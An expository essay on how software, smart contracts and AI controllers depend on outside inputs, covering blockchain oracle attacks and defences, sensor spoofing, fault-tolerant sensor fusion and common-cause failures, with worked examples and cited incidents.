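Patcas and colleagues analysed a reactor computer that has this problem. After a shutdown signal, the program must cancel the signal once the pressure is at or below 2,400 units, and keep it on while the pressure is between 2,400 and 2,450. The converter that reports the pressure to the program can be off by about 5 units. It may report 2,400 when the true pressure is 2,398 and the program should cancel the signal, or when the true pressure is 2,404 and the program should keep the signal on. No software can meet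 this requirement with this converter, because the reading can be the same in both cases.

The crop insurance has the same problem. A reading of 31 millimetres may come from an accurate gauge in a drought or a covered gauge in a wet season. The insurer should pay in the first case and refuse in the second, but a contract that receives only the figure 31 cannot do both. The inbound half of the oracle problem can be stated as a theorem that no contract can respond differently to two situations that give it the same input.

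The program needs an action that is acceptable in every state consistent with its input *i*. The set of those states is K(*i*). When the effects of each action are predictable, a correct program exists if and only if, for every possible *i*, there is an action that belongs to A(*m*) for every *m* in K(*i*). Patcas and colleagues prove a more general version, which also allows for imprecise output devices and requires the sensors to produce some reading in every state that matters.

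Engineers can often make such an action available by loosening the requirement. Suppose the reactor must never miss a shutdown at 2,450 units, but an unnecessary shutdown at slightly lower pressure is tolerable. The program can then start a shutdown whenever the reading is 2,445 or more. A pressure of 2,450 never produces a reading below 2,445, so the program never misses a required shutdown, but it may also shut the reactor down at a true pressure of 2,440. The drone model that allows gusts from every direction uses the same idea, because it requires a flight plan to be acceptable in more states than will ever occur.

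Loosening the requirement works when one action is harmless in every situation, but not every problem has such an action. Keeping the spoilers locked is safe in the air but dangerous on a short, wet runway. Paying every farmer would be acceptable to the farmers but ruin the insurer. The alternative is to change the inputs. In one of Jackson's examples, a customer wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. Conventional lift equipment cannot identify who pressed a button or who left, so he treats this as a problem of changing the environment, for instance by adding equipment, rather than writing software.

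An added assumption can also remove the problem on paper. K(*i*) contains only the states that the world assumptions W allow. If W includes "nobody tampers with the gauge", K(31) no longer contains the state where the gauge is covered. Paying is then the right action in every remaining state, so a proof succeeds, but the contract has no more information about the rain than before. A reviewer judging a proof can therefore ask which states its assumptions exclude and how anyone knows that those states do not occur.

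### Where verified systems fail

If proofs work as intended, the remaining bugs in verified systems should lie outside what the proofs cover. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues tested this on IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that coordinate data across several computers and come with machine-checked proofs. Through code review and testing, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the protocols to the network, the disk and the operating system, three were in the specifications, two were in the verification tools, and none were in the verified protocols.

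In the four-variable model, most of these bugs were false statements about IN and OUT. They were fairly easy to find once someone knew where to look, and a testing tool that Fonseca and colleagues built for these boundaries could detect 13 of the 16 automatically. The sample is small and the systems were research prototypes, but the result supports both sides of the argument about verification, because the proofs eliminated bugs in the code they covered but users could still get wrong answers.

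seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with one another. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its C code implements its specification. They state openly that this proof assumed the compiler, a small amount of assembly code, the start-up code, the handling of the processor's caches and the hardware were all correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler for some processors by checking the machine code directly. The hardware must still be trusted, and devices that can write to memory without going through the processor must be either trusted or controlled. Publishing a proof's assumptions makes it more useful because engineers can work on them one at a time.

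Such a guarantee can hold up under attack. HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, used formally verified components, including seL4, to rebuild the software of several vehicles, among them Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter. DARPA gave a team of professional hackers access to a less critical part of the helicopter's computer, and they could not break out of it to reach the flight controls. Ammann's plan for ARIA cites HACMS as evidence that high-assurance software is possible in principle. The proofs applied to the software route that the hackers tried. They would not have kept out a false position signal, because it would have entered through a channel that was supposed to reach the flight controls.

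AI-written code has shown the same pattern. In 2026 Kiran Gopinathan tested lean-zip, a file compression library that AI agents had written and verified in Lean, by feeding it large numbers of malformed files. He found no faults in the verified compression code, but he did find a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on, and a way to crash the library's archive reader, which nobody had verified. AI had made the proofs easier to produce but had not extended them to the runtime or the archive reader.

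That boundary is much wider for a physical task. When NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021, a navigation system compared camera images of the ground with a map to steer it away from hazards. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had used a formal tool, Questa PropCheck, to check properties of that system's digital design for every legal input, because simulation could cover only some of them. They did not prove that the rover would land safely, which would have required assumptions about the parachute, the thrusters, the atmosphere on the day and the accuracy of the map, as well as the assumption that the system would receive only legal inputs on Mars. The rover did land safely, but one success is weak evidence for so many assumptions.

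### Fetzer's objection

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that nobody can prove a program correct if "program" means something that runs on a physical machine. A proof can establish what follows from the definition of an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but a running program causes physical events. Whether a particular chip behaves like the abstract machine in the proof is an empirical question, and empirical evidence never amounts to deductive proof. Fetzer concluded that verification could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable guarantee of how a program will perform.

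The article, in *Communications of the ACM*, caused an uproar. Ten computer scientists, among them David Gries and Nancy Leveson, signed a letter condemning the journal for publishing it. They objected that Fetzer was attacking a claim people in the field did not make, since verification had never been meant to give absolute certainty about physical machines. The logician Jon Barwise was more sympathetic and treated the dispute as part of a general question about applied mathematics, in which people always reason about a model of the subject. An engineer's calculation for a bridge has the same limitation, but it is still a good reason to trust the bridge if the model is accurate.

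Both replies accept Fetzer's central point, which fits easily into the formula W, S ⊢ R as one more sentence in W, stating that the hardware executes instructions as its manual describes. The proof was already conditional and remains so. Fetzer's argument does not account for some conditions being much better supported than others. Jackson observes that although the physical reality underneath a computer is informal, its makers have carefully constructed it so that programmers can rely on the formal description for practical purposes. Nobody designed runways, weather or people to match a formal description, so the assumption that a processor adds correctly deserves far more confidence than the assumption that an aircraft on the ground will compress both of its struts.

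## How smart contracts take in outside facts, and how that fails

In the four-variable model, an oracle belongs with the sensors, in the IN relation. Engineers can test a reactor's pressure converter and measure its error. Blockchain developers have a harder task, because the people who supply a smart contract's inputs may be anonymous and may profit from supplying false ones.

*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", 2021) compares 17 oracle systems by breaking each into the same steps. A data source, such as a rain gauge or a database, holds a record of the fact. One or more reporters send that record to the blockchain, where the system combines their reports into a single value. Some systems then allow time for disputes.

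### One signed feed

In the simplest design, one reporter signs a figure and sends it to the contract, which checks the signature and uses the figure. The crop insurance with a single weather station works this way, as did early services such as Oraclize. The farmer and the insurer have to trust the reporter, everyone with access to its signing key, and the gauge or database that supplies the figure.

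A reporter that copies a figure from a website can't prove to anyone else that the page wasn't altered on the way. HTTPS, the protocol that secures web connections, lets only the reporter's own computer confirm this. Some services add a notary to vouch for the data. Others fetch the data inside secure hardware, which shifts the trust to the chip's manufacturer.

If the parties trust a reporter this much, they could let it run the whole policy. *SoK* gives practical reasons not to. A respected institution is more likely to agree to publish data than to operate a platform, and replacing an unreliable reporter may take less work than rebuilding the system.

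### The median of many reports

Several reporters are safer than one only if the system combines their figures well. Synthetix, a trading platform, averaged two price feeds. When one feed gave a price 1,000 times too high, the average was about 500 times too high, and Synthetix lost several million dollars, according to *SoK*.

Many systems use the median instead. Suppose 21 stations report the season's rainfall, so that the median is the 11th figure in order of size. If 10 stations lie and 11 are honest, the median can't fall outside the range of the honest figures. If it were higher than all of them, at least 11 figures would be below it, and there is room for only 10. The same reasoning shows that it can't be lower than all of them. If 11 stations lie, the median can fall outside that range. For example, they can all report zero, which fills the lowest 11 places and makes the median zero.

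Keeping the median within the honest range may still not be enough. If the honest stations measured between 48 and 53 millimetres, ten dishonest stations that report zero will pull the median down to 48, and the policy will pay. If they report 1,000, the median will rise to 53, and the policy won't pay. A minority can therefore decide a close case, because a small difference in rainfall determines whether the contract pays in full or not at all.

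The calculation also assumes 21 separate reporters. One person might run 11 of them under different names, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Oracle systems guard against this by keeping a list of approved reporters or requiring a deposit from each one. Reporters may also save effort by copying one another, so some systems make everyone submit a sealed answer before anyone reveals theirs.

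Separate, honest reporters can still all be wrong at once. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) warns that medians help only when feeds are independent, timely and hard to manipulate together, and that supposedly decentralised reporters may rely on the same exchange's data or the same cloud provider. If all 21 reporters used the same covered rain gauge, they would all honestly report 31 millimetres. Reporters can also all be late, as on "Black Thursday" in 2020, when heavy traffic on the Ethereum blockchain kept them from updating the prices used by MakerDAO, a lending system. When the updates arrived, the prices jumped and set off mass forced sales.

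### Votes that reward agreement

A median can't settle questions such as whether two governments have reached a deal, so some oracles let people vote on them, usually with one vote per token they hold. The system can't check which votes are correct, so it rewards those that match the majority. Its designers hope that each voter will expect the others to tell the truth and therefore tell it too. Users have to trust whoever holds most of the tokens, and trust that voters do expect one another to be truthful.

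Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, describes a bribe that exploits those expectations. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, credits the idea to Andrew Miller. Suppose voters must decide whether less than 50 millimetres of rain fell, the true answer is no, and everyone who votes with the majority earns $10. An attacker promises $11 to each person who votes yes, payable only if "no" wins. A single voter then faces these payoffs, in dollars:

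| Your vote | Most others vote no | Most others vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 0 |
| Yes, without the bribe | 0 | 10 |
| Yes, with the bribe | 11 | 10 |

Voters normally earn the most by voting as the others do, but the bribe makes "yes" the more profitable vote whatever the others do, even for a voter who is sure that the attack will fail. If everyone votes "yes" for this reason, "yes" wins and the attacker pays nothing, because the bribe is due only if "yes" loses. In Buterin's notation, the reward is P and the bribe is P + ε, where ε can be as small as the attacker likes.

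The attacker still needs enough money to make the promise credible. With 101 voters, the attacker would owe the most, $550, if 50 people voted yes and lost. A smart contract can hold that sum and guarantee the payment. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) shows that such promises are practical by presenting working bribery contracts aimed at Ethereum's validators, who approve new blocks. One of these contracts buys validators' votes for a competing version of the chain.

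Token voters have less to lose from a corrupt result if each holds only a few tokens. This weakens a common defence of token votes, which is that a corrupt result would lower the token's value and so hurt the voters. Newman makes a corresponding point, in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, about the miners who secure some blockchains. Spreading power among many small miners can make a majority cheaper to bribe, because a small miner's choice barely affects whether an attack succeeds and most of the damage falls on others.

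Buterin prefers a defence in which voters put down large deposits and lose them if they are in the minority in a close vote. If each deposit is $1,000, the bribe has to exceed $1,010 per voter, and the attacker in the example needs more than $50,500 instead of $550. The attacker would still pay nothing if the bribe succeeded, but fewer people could make a credible offer. Buterin concedes that Bitcoin is open to a similar bribe and has survived, perhaps because enough participants are honest to make an attacker doubt that the bribe would work.

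### Claims that stand unless someone objects

Voting on every question would be slow, so "optimistic" oracles hold a vote only when somebody disputes a claim. Polymarket uses one called UMA. Polymarket describes the process in its documentation:

1. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects, the answer becomes final after about two hours.
2. Anyone can dispute the answer by posting an equal bond. The first dispute leads to a new proposal.
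3. If someone disputes the new proposal as well, a debate of 24 to 48 hours follows. Holders of UMA's token then vote for about two days.

The system returns an answer that either went unchallenged or won the vote. Users have to trust that somebody who knows the truth is watching and will risk a bond to dispute a false answer, and that the voters will then agree. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 159,447 proposals on Polymarket and 1,604 disputes, about one in a hundred. The low dispute rate makes the system cheap to run, but it doesn't show that the undisputed proposals were right, because a false claim also stands if nobody notices it.

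Voters can also have a financial stake in the disputes they decide. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports a Wall Street Journal analysis that linked at least 60 per cent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had bet on the outcome. One prominent voter defended the practice by saying that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". Voting power was also concentrated, with the ten largest wallets holding more than half of it in most disputes.

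UMA has since brought back some of the trusted parties that blockchains were supposed to remove. A 2025 update restricted proposals to approved addresses, although anyone may still dispute them, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. The security firm OpenZeppelin, which audited the newer code, also lists controls over who may ask a question and who may settle it.

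### When corruption pays

An attack on an oracle pays when the attacker can gain more from a false answer than it costs to produce one. *SoK* calls these amounts the profit from corruption and the cost of corruption. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, turn the comparison into a rule for prediction markets. Voters commit a total deposit W to a question, an attacker needs a fraction α of it to control the vote, and a false answer is worth at most π to the attacker. If attackers always lose the deposits they vote with, manipulation cannot be profitable as long as

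```
α × W ≥ π
```

If half the votes decide the result and a false answer is worth $1 million, the deposits must total at least $2 million. That total is too low if the same deposits back several questions. With three such questions, an attacker who controls half of the $2 million can falsify all three answers, gaining $3 million and losing only $1 million. Liu and colleagues' proposed protocol therefore requires $6 million for the three questions together, and limits how much each voter's deposit can count towards all of them. They prove that no group of voters can then profit from manipulation.

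For this proof, Liu and colleagues assume that each question has a definite right answer, that someone appeals every manipulated result to a higher authority, and that this authority recognises the manipulation and confiscates the deposits. Their protocol thus depends on a trusted authority, but only in disputed cases. If the authority caught only half of all manipulations, the deposits would have to be twice as large to keep the expected loss above the gain.

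The value of π is also hard to know. A market's own records show how much money in that market depends on the answer, but *SoK* points out that an attacker may profit elsewhere. The cost of corruption is the cost of the cheapest method, which may not involve the reporters.

### Four kinds of failure

Attackers took more than $400 million from blockchain finance in 41 oracle manipulations in 2022, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*. Oracle incidents include several kinds that need different remedies: false reports, true reports of a manipulated quantity, correct data put through a wrong formula, and disputes over what a question meant.

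Like the Synthetix price, the result of a Polymarket bet in March 2025 was a false report. The bet, which had about $7 million in trading volume, was on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Liu and colleagues recount that someone proposed "yes" although no qualifying agreement existed. Someone else challenged the proposal, but UMA's voting process accepted it. Anyone could have checked the public evidence, but the contract paid according to the vote, and UMA had no independent check on the vote.

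Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform, lost over $110 million in October 2022 even though its oracle correctly reported the market price of the platform's token, MNGO. The token was thinly traded, and a trader bought enough of it to raise its price many times over, then borrowed other users' money against the inflated value of his position. Taking the median of more reports would not have helped, because honest reporters would all have reported the manipulated price.

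This kind of manipulation can be very cheap when a contract takes its price from an automated exchange on the blockchain. Many such exchanges keep a pool of two currencies and set the price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. If a pool holds 1,000 tokens and 1,000 dollars, a token costs about a dollar. A trader who pays in another 1,000 dollars receives 500 tokens, because 500 × 2,000 equals 1,000 × 1,000. The pool now holds four dollars for every token, so the quoted price has quadrupled. The trader can borrow the money through a flash loan, which must be repaid within the same transaction. Harvest Finance's users lost $33 million to a price manipulation in 2020 (samczsun, 2020, *So you want to use a price oracle*). Averaging the price over a longer period helps, because the attacker then has to keep it high for longer.

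Physical quantities can be manipulated too. Some carbon markets pay landowners according to how much carbon their soil holds, and *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) explains that drying the soil can make the estimate too high. The oracle then relays a true reading of soil that someone has deliberately altered.

It has still not been proved that anyone heated the Paris airport thermometer to win a bet. The readings spiked on 6 and 15 April 2026, and Insurance Journal reports that betting on each of those days was more than double the usual volume. The French weather service told DL News that its complaint rested partly on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments", and the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May, but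 in July *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), by the French gambling regulator ANJ, still said only that sensors "may have been hacked". If somebody did use a hairdryer, the thermometer correctly measured the air around it, and no deposit by UMA's voters could have changed the fact that the cost of corruption was the price of a hairdryer, a tiny fraction of the bettor's winnings.

Moonwell, a lending service, lost money through a wrong formula. Its users borrow against cryptocurrency that they deposit, and if the deposit's value falls too far, anyone may repay the loan and take the deposit. On 15 February 2026 Moonwell began to misprice cbETH, a token backed by the cryptocurrency ether. Catenaa's *Moonwell Oracle Error Triggers $1.8M Bad Debt* (2026) describes the mistake, which amounts to this:

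```
Correct:   price in dollars = (ether per cbETH) × (dollars per ether)
Deployed:  price in dollars = (ether per cbETH)
```

Moonwell's contract left out a multiplication and so valued a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12. Automated traders repaid small debts, took large deposits, and left Moonwell with $1.78 million in bad debt. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 co-wrote the faulty code, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026). Moonwell had already lost almost $3.7 million in November 2025 after mispricing a different asset, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. Formal verification suits errors like this because the mistake was in the program rather than in the outside data. Checking the code against a specification that gave the unit of every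 number would have exposed the mistake, unless the specification's author had left out the same multiplication.

In other cases, people agree on the facts but dispute what the question means. The company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May 2026 and disclosed the sale on 1 June. A Polymarket contract with more than $60 million in trading volume had asked whether it would sell any by 31 May. Strategy had sold before the deadline passed but announced the sale afterward. The Defiant reported that two proposals to settle the contract as "no" were challenged, which sent the question to a vote. That same month, a $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled over whether an interim agreement could count as "permanent" peace, according to *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026).

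Such disputes come from a fault in the specification, so better sensors and honest voters can't settle them. Polymarket sometimes repairs the specification by adding a clarification after trading has begun. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications by market creators, most of them added after the contract had sent its question to the oracle. Traders who bought before a clarification were betting on a different text, though the clarification may well be sensible.

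### What carries over to AI systems

As with a smart contract, anyone who could gain from an AI controller's actions has a reason to falsify its inputs. The thermometer in Paris was used for weather forecasting before bets on Polymarket gave people a reason to heat it. Similarly, a sensor that was secure enough for a control-room display may not be secure enough when an AI uses it to switch parts of a power grid on and off. Engineers need to reassess a sensor's security whenever a new system starts to rely on it.

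Comparing the cost of an attack with its profit is less reassuring for a power grid than for a bet, because it assumes that attackers want to make money. A hostile state or a terrorist may be willing to lose money, so π has no obvious limit and the defence has to make the attack difficult, not merely unprofitable.

AI operators have one large advantage over blockchain users because they can accept a trusted party. Blockchain oracles use tokens, votes and bonds largely because their users don't want to depend on any single institution. A hospital can buy its sensors from a known supplier, sign a contract with it, inspect its work and sue it. Kalshi, a regulated American rival of Polymarket, already settles its own disputes. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* cites the oracle trilemma, a result that no oracle protocol can maximise scale,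 decentralisation and truthfulness at once. An operator that doesn't need decentralisation can give it up, but it will still face manipulated quantities, wrong formulas and unclear questions, because these can arise even when the reporter is honest.

Bonds work poorly for AI systems that rely on sensors, because they deter people who have money to lose and can choose whether to lie. A thermometer with a worn part can give wrong readings when nobody is lying. The company that maintains the thermometer could post a bond, which would give it a reason to replace worn parts on time, but the bond would not help the AI identify which of today's readings is wrong.

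Optimistic systems also need time to settle on an answer. A bettor can wait two hours for an undisputed answer, or several days for a disputed one, but a drone in a gust of wind has to act at once. The design is better suited to slower decisions, such as whether to fill an order for DNA. A synthesis company could hold each order for a day while outside reviewers looked for reasons to object, if someone paid them to. Liu and colleagues estimate that for 99 per cent of the prediction markets their protocol accepts, rewards of about $120 or less would get enough voters to check the evidence. Judging whether a DNA sequence is dangerous would probably cost more.

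The largest difference is whether a mistake can be remedied afterward. In the protocol that Liu and colleagues propose, an appeal does not reverse a false settlement, but the confiscated deposits can compensate the people who lost money. That is a reasonable remedy for a bet, where the loss is financial. If a false reading leads an AI to release a pathogen or cut the power to a hospital, confiscating a deposit will not undo any deaths, so the operator has to keep a single false reading from triggering such an action.

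## Sensor data, redundancy and spoofing

A hospital or a power company can buy sensors from suppliers it trusts and still get wrong readings. The usual remedy is redundancy, which means installing several sensors and comparing their readings. Mathematicians have worked out how many wrong sensors this comparison can tolerate, but their proofs all assume a limit on how many will be wrong at once.

### Noise, drift, failure and spoofing

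Every sensor has some noise, or small random errors. *On Precision Bound of Distributed Fault Tolerant Sensor Fusion Algorithms* (Ao, Wang and colleagues, 2015) attributes it to the physical interactions through which a sensor collects its data. If the errors are independent, the average of 100 readings is typically off by only a tenth as much as a single reading. Averaging doesn't correct drift, a slow shift that affects every reading alike. If a thermometer reads half a degree high after years of use, someone has to compare it with a better one to detect the error. Sensors can also fail outright, which is easy to notice when a sensor goes dead but hard when it sticks at a plausible value.

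Spoofing means feeding a sensor a false signal, so that it reports something untrue while working as designed. A GPS receiver, for example, calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals from satellites. These signals are weak when they reach the receiver, and a nearby transmitter can replace them with counterfeits. Like the covered rain gauges in Colorado, the receiver still works as designed, and it calculates correctly from the signals it gets. A technician who tested it afterwards would find no fault, because the error was in the IN relation, which assumed that the signals came from satellites.

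Cars have the same weakness. In a peer-reviewed 2013 study, Yasser Shoukry, Paulo Tabuada and colleagues showed on real equipment that false wheel-speed signals could mislead an anti-lock braking system. The braking computer would follow its specification throughout such an attack, but Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) write in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* that the attack could make drivers lose control.

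### Satellite navigation in aviation

Aviation has some of the best current figures on interference with satellite signals. Jamming drowns out the signals, while spoofing imitates them. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that reports of jamming were 67 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2023, and reports of spoofing were 193 per cent higher.

Data recorded automatically by aircraft also show a rise, and unlike crew reports, they don't increase just because crews pay more attention. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives 28.1 losses of GPS per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. Some of these losses may have natural causes, such as solar storms. The rate barely rose between 2024 and 2025, but these figures count only lost signals, and in February 2026 IATA was still developing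 a way to count false ones.

EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator, listed 49 regions of airspace, from Poland to Myanmar, as the most affected in the 30 days to 25 November 2026. EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach to an airport, according to RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), a digest of an Aviation Week article. According to the article, the true number is believed to be 50 times higher. That would be about 300,000 incidents, though a multiplier this large can only be a rough guess.

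Spoofing is plausibly underreported because it is hard to notice. Pilots usually see at once that jamming has cut off the signal, and can switch to another way of navigating. A spoofed receiver keeps displaying a position, sometimes without any cockpit warning, according to IATA. EASA looks for spoofing by calculating the speed between two reported positions of an aircraft and flagging physically impossible speeds. This test can catch a sudden jump, but not a false position that changes at a believable speed. The US Federal Aviation Administration lacks the tools to detect spoofing as it happens and investigates incidents only after someone reports them, according to *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

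### Comparing sensors by their intervals

Suppose four thermometers measure the temperature of a storage tank, and a cooling system has to start if the tank gets warmer than 15 degrees. Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, describes a way to turn a control program that cannot tolerate sensor failures into one that can. An engineer first replaces each sensor's single number with an interval, wide enough to contain the true value if the sensor is working properly. The four thermometers might then report:

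```
A: [10, 12]
B: [11, 13]
C: [11.5, 14]
D: [20, 22]
```

A sensor counts as faulty if its interval does not contain the true value, whatever the cause, including spoofing. Suppose at most *f* of *n* sensors are faulty. Then at least *n* − *f* intervals contain the true value, so it must lie where at least *n* − *f* intervals overlap. Marzullo's method returns the smallest interval that contains all such points.

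With four thermometers and at most one fault, at least three intervals must overlap. A, B and C overlap from 11.5 degrees, where C begins, to 12, where A ends, so the tank's temperature is in that range and D is faulty. This range is narrower than any of the four intervals, and the cooling system stays off.

Suppose that A, B and C are mounted beside a cold-water pipe, and the tank is really at 21 degrees. All three correctly measure the chilled metal around them. The calculation still gives 11.5 to 12 degrees and still implies that D is faulty, though D is the only thermometer that gives the tank's temperature correctly. The derivation is valid, but its premise that at most one thermometer was faulty is false.

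Changing *f* changes the answer:

| Assumed maximum of faulty sensors | Intervals that must overlap | Where the temperature can be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | Nowhere |
| 1 | 3 | 11.5 to 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 11 to 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 to 14, or 20 to 22 |

The four intervals in the top row have no point in common, so at least one thermometer must be faulty. Readings can therefore refute an assumption, but they cannot confirm one in the same way, because these intervals are compatible with one fault or with three.

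Allowing for more faults also makes the answer less precise. In the table, the range is half a degree wide if one thermometer may be faulty and 2 degrees wide if two may be. More sensors limit this loss of precision. If *f* is less than a third of *n*, the answer is never wider than the widest correct interval. *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) reports that in simulations of ten sensors, Marzullo's method performed well until more than a third were faulty.

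Like the median of blockchain reporters, Marzullo's method relies on a limit to the number of bad inputs, but it also accounts for each input's precision. Computers use a refined version to set their clocks over the internet, choosing among time servers that may be wrong.

### Recovering the state of a moving system

Sensors on a vehicle often measure different things, so their readings need not overlap at all. They can still be checked against one another because the vehicle obeys the laws of motion. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, which appeared in a journal in 2014, worked out when this is enough to defeat an attacker. They describe the system with two equations:

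```
x(t+1) = A x(t)
y(t)   = C x(t) + e(t)
```

Here *x*(*t*) is the state at time *t*, such as a position and a speed. The matrix A describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and C describes what each sensor would read without interference. The vector *e*(*t*) is what the attacker adds to the readings. It is zero for every sensor the attacker does not control, and for the others it can be any number at any time. (The equations leave out the vehicle's own control commands, which the computer knows and can subtract.)

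A system is observable if its sensor readings over time determine its state. The main result, as Shoukry and Tabuada state it, is that when an attacker can control up to *s* sensors, the state can be recovered if and only if the system remains observable after any 2*s* sensors are removed.

The number is 2*s* rather than *s* because the computer can't identify the compromised sensors. Suppose two states would produce different readings on only 2*s* sensors. In the first state, an attacker can take over half of these sensors and make them show what the second state would produce. In the second state, an attacker can take over the other half and make them show what the first state would produce. The computer receives the same readings in both cases, so no program can tell them apart, as with the covered rain gauge.

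In the other direction, suppose two different states could both explain the readings, each with at most *s* attacked sensors. At most 2*s* sensors are attacked under one explanation or the other, and the readings from the rest must fit both states. Removing those sensors would therefore leave a system that cannot distinguish the two states, which contradicts the condition.

Resilience to spoofing depends on what the sensors measure as well as how many there are. Consider a robot on a straight track with two position sensors and five speed sensors. Two successive positions reveal the speed, so a single position sensor makes the robot observable. Speed sensors alone do not, because they never reveal where the robot started. If one position sensor puts a wall 2 metres away and the other puts it 4 metres away, the five speed sensors cannot show which is right. The robot therefore cannot recover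 its position if an attacker may control one of its seven sensors. Three position sensors alone would be enough to recover it.

No system can recover its state once half of its sensors are under attack. Fawzi and colleagues prove that "almost all" systems can tolerate the largest possible number of attacked sensors, which is the largest whole number below half. Here "almost all" means that matrices with entries chosen at random would reach this maximum with probability one, but engineers do not choose sensors at random. A speed sensor does not measure position, which puts an exact zero in the matrix C and makes the robot one of the exceptions. Finding out how many attacks a particular system can tolerate may require checking a number of sensor combinations that doubles with each added sensor.

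*Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a survey, restates the 2*s* condition and its assumption that the attacker controls the same set of sensors throughout. Fawzi and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that taking over a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state. That is reasonable for an attacker who has to break into devices one at a time. But a false satellite signal can reach every receiver on a vehicle at once, so a limit on the number of attacked receivers is hard to justify. The basic theorem also assumes that the matrices are accurate and that the sensors not under attack have no noise.

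*Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) considers what a controller can do when the 2*s* condition fails. It notes that if a system stays observable after losing any *s* sensors, only a finite number of states can explain the readings; otherwise there may be infinitely many. The proposed controller looks for an action that is safe in every plausible state. The robot, for instance, has two plausible positions and can brake as if the wall were 2 metres away. The same remedy made the reactor problem solvable, where a shutdown slightly too early was acceptable.

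The same four researchers extended the approach to systems with more complicated equations of motion in *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025), and tested it on a simulated vehicle with some compromised sensors. The attacker may know everything about the system, including its defences, and inject any signal, but can still control at most *s* sensors. The guarantee holds only while at least one action is safe in every plausible state.

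### When sensors fail together

Probability offers another way to limit the number of faults. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two redundant components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/*n*, they fail together at a rate of at most 1/*n*². They suggest this could apply to a self-driving car that detects objects by laser, camera and radar. Two independent sensors that each fail once in 1,000 uses would fail together once in a million.

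The calculation depends heavily on independence. Suppose that 5 per cent of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a shared power supply or heavy fog. Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure and write the shared fraction as β. If *p* is the failure rate of each sensor, then approximately:

```
P(both fail) = β × p      + ((1 − β) × p)²
             = 0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)²
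             = 0.000051
```

Joint failures now happen about 51 times in a million uses instead of once. Almost all of them come from the shared cause, so a third sensor with the same weakness would reduce the figure only from 51 to 50. If the sensors were fully independent, a third would reduce the joint rate from one in a million to one in a billion. The 5 per cent is only an illustration, but β has to fall to about 0.1 per cent before the joint rate drops to two in a million.

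It is difficult to show that β is so small. An engineer would need about three million uses without a joint failure to be 95 per cent confident that the joint rate is below one in a million. The conditions during those uses would also have to resemble future conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a self-driving car's test record may stop being valid if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars. The joint rate also covers only accidental failures, and an attacker who needs to fool both sensors will try to do so even if they rarely fail together by chance.

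In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that measured how often separately written programs fail together. They tested 27 programs, each written by a different programmer to the same specification, on a million inputs. On 1,255 of those inputs, at least two programs failed, far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs were harder than others, so programmers who had never worked together made mistakes on the same ones. The result shows that separate development is weak evidence of independent failure, though it doesn't give a value of β for cameras or radar. Perception software trained on similar data could also fail on the same inputs.

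This kind of failure has happened in flight. In November 2014 a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was climbing after take-off from Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, froze at nearly the same position. Comparing three sensors protects against one bad reading, but here a single cause had produced two, and the flight computers relied on them because they agreed. As the aircraft sped up, the frozen value came to indicate an approaching stall, and the computers pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control.

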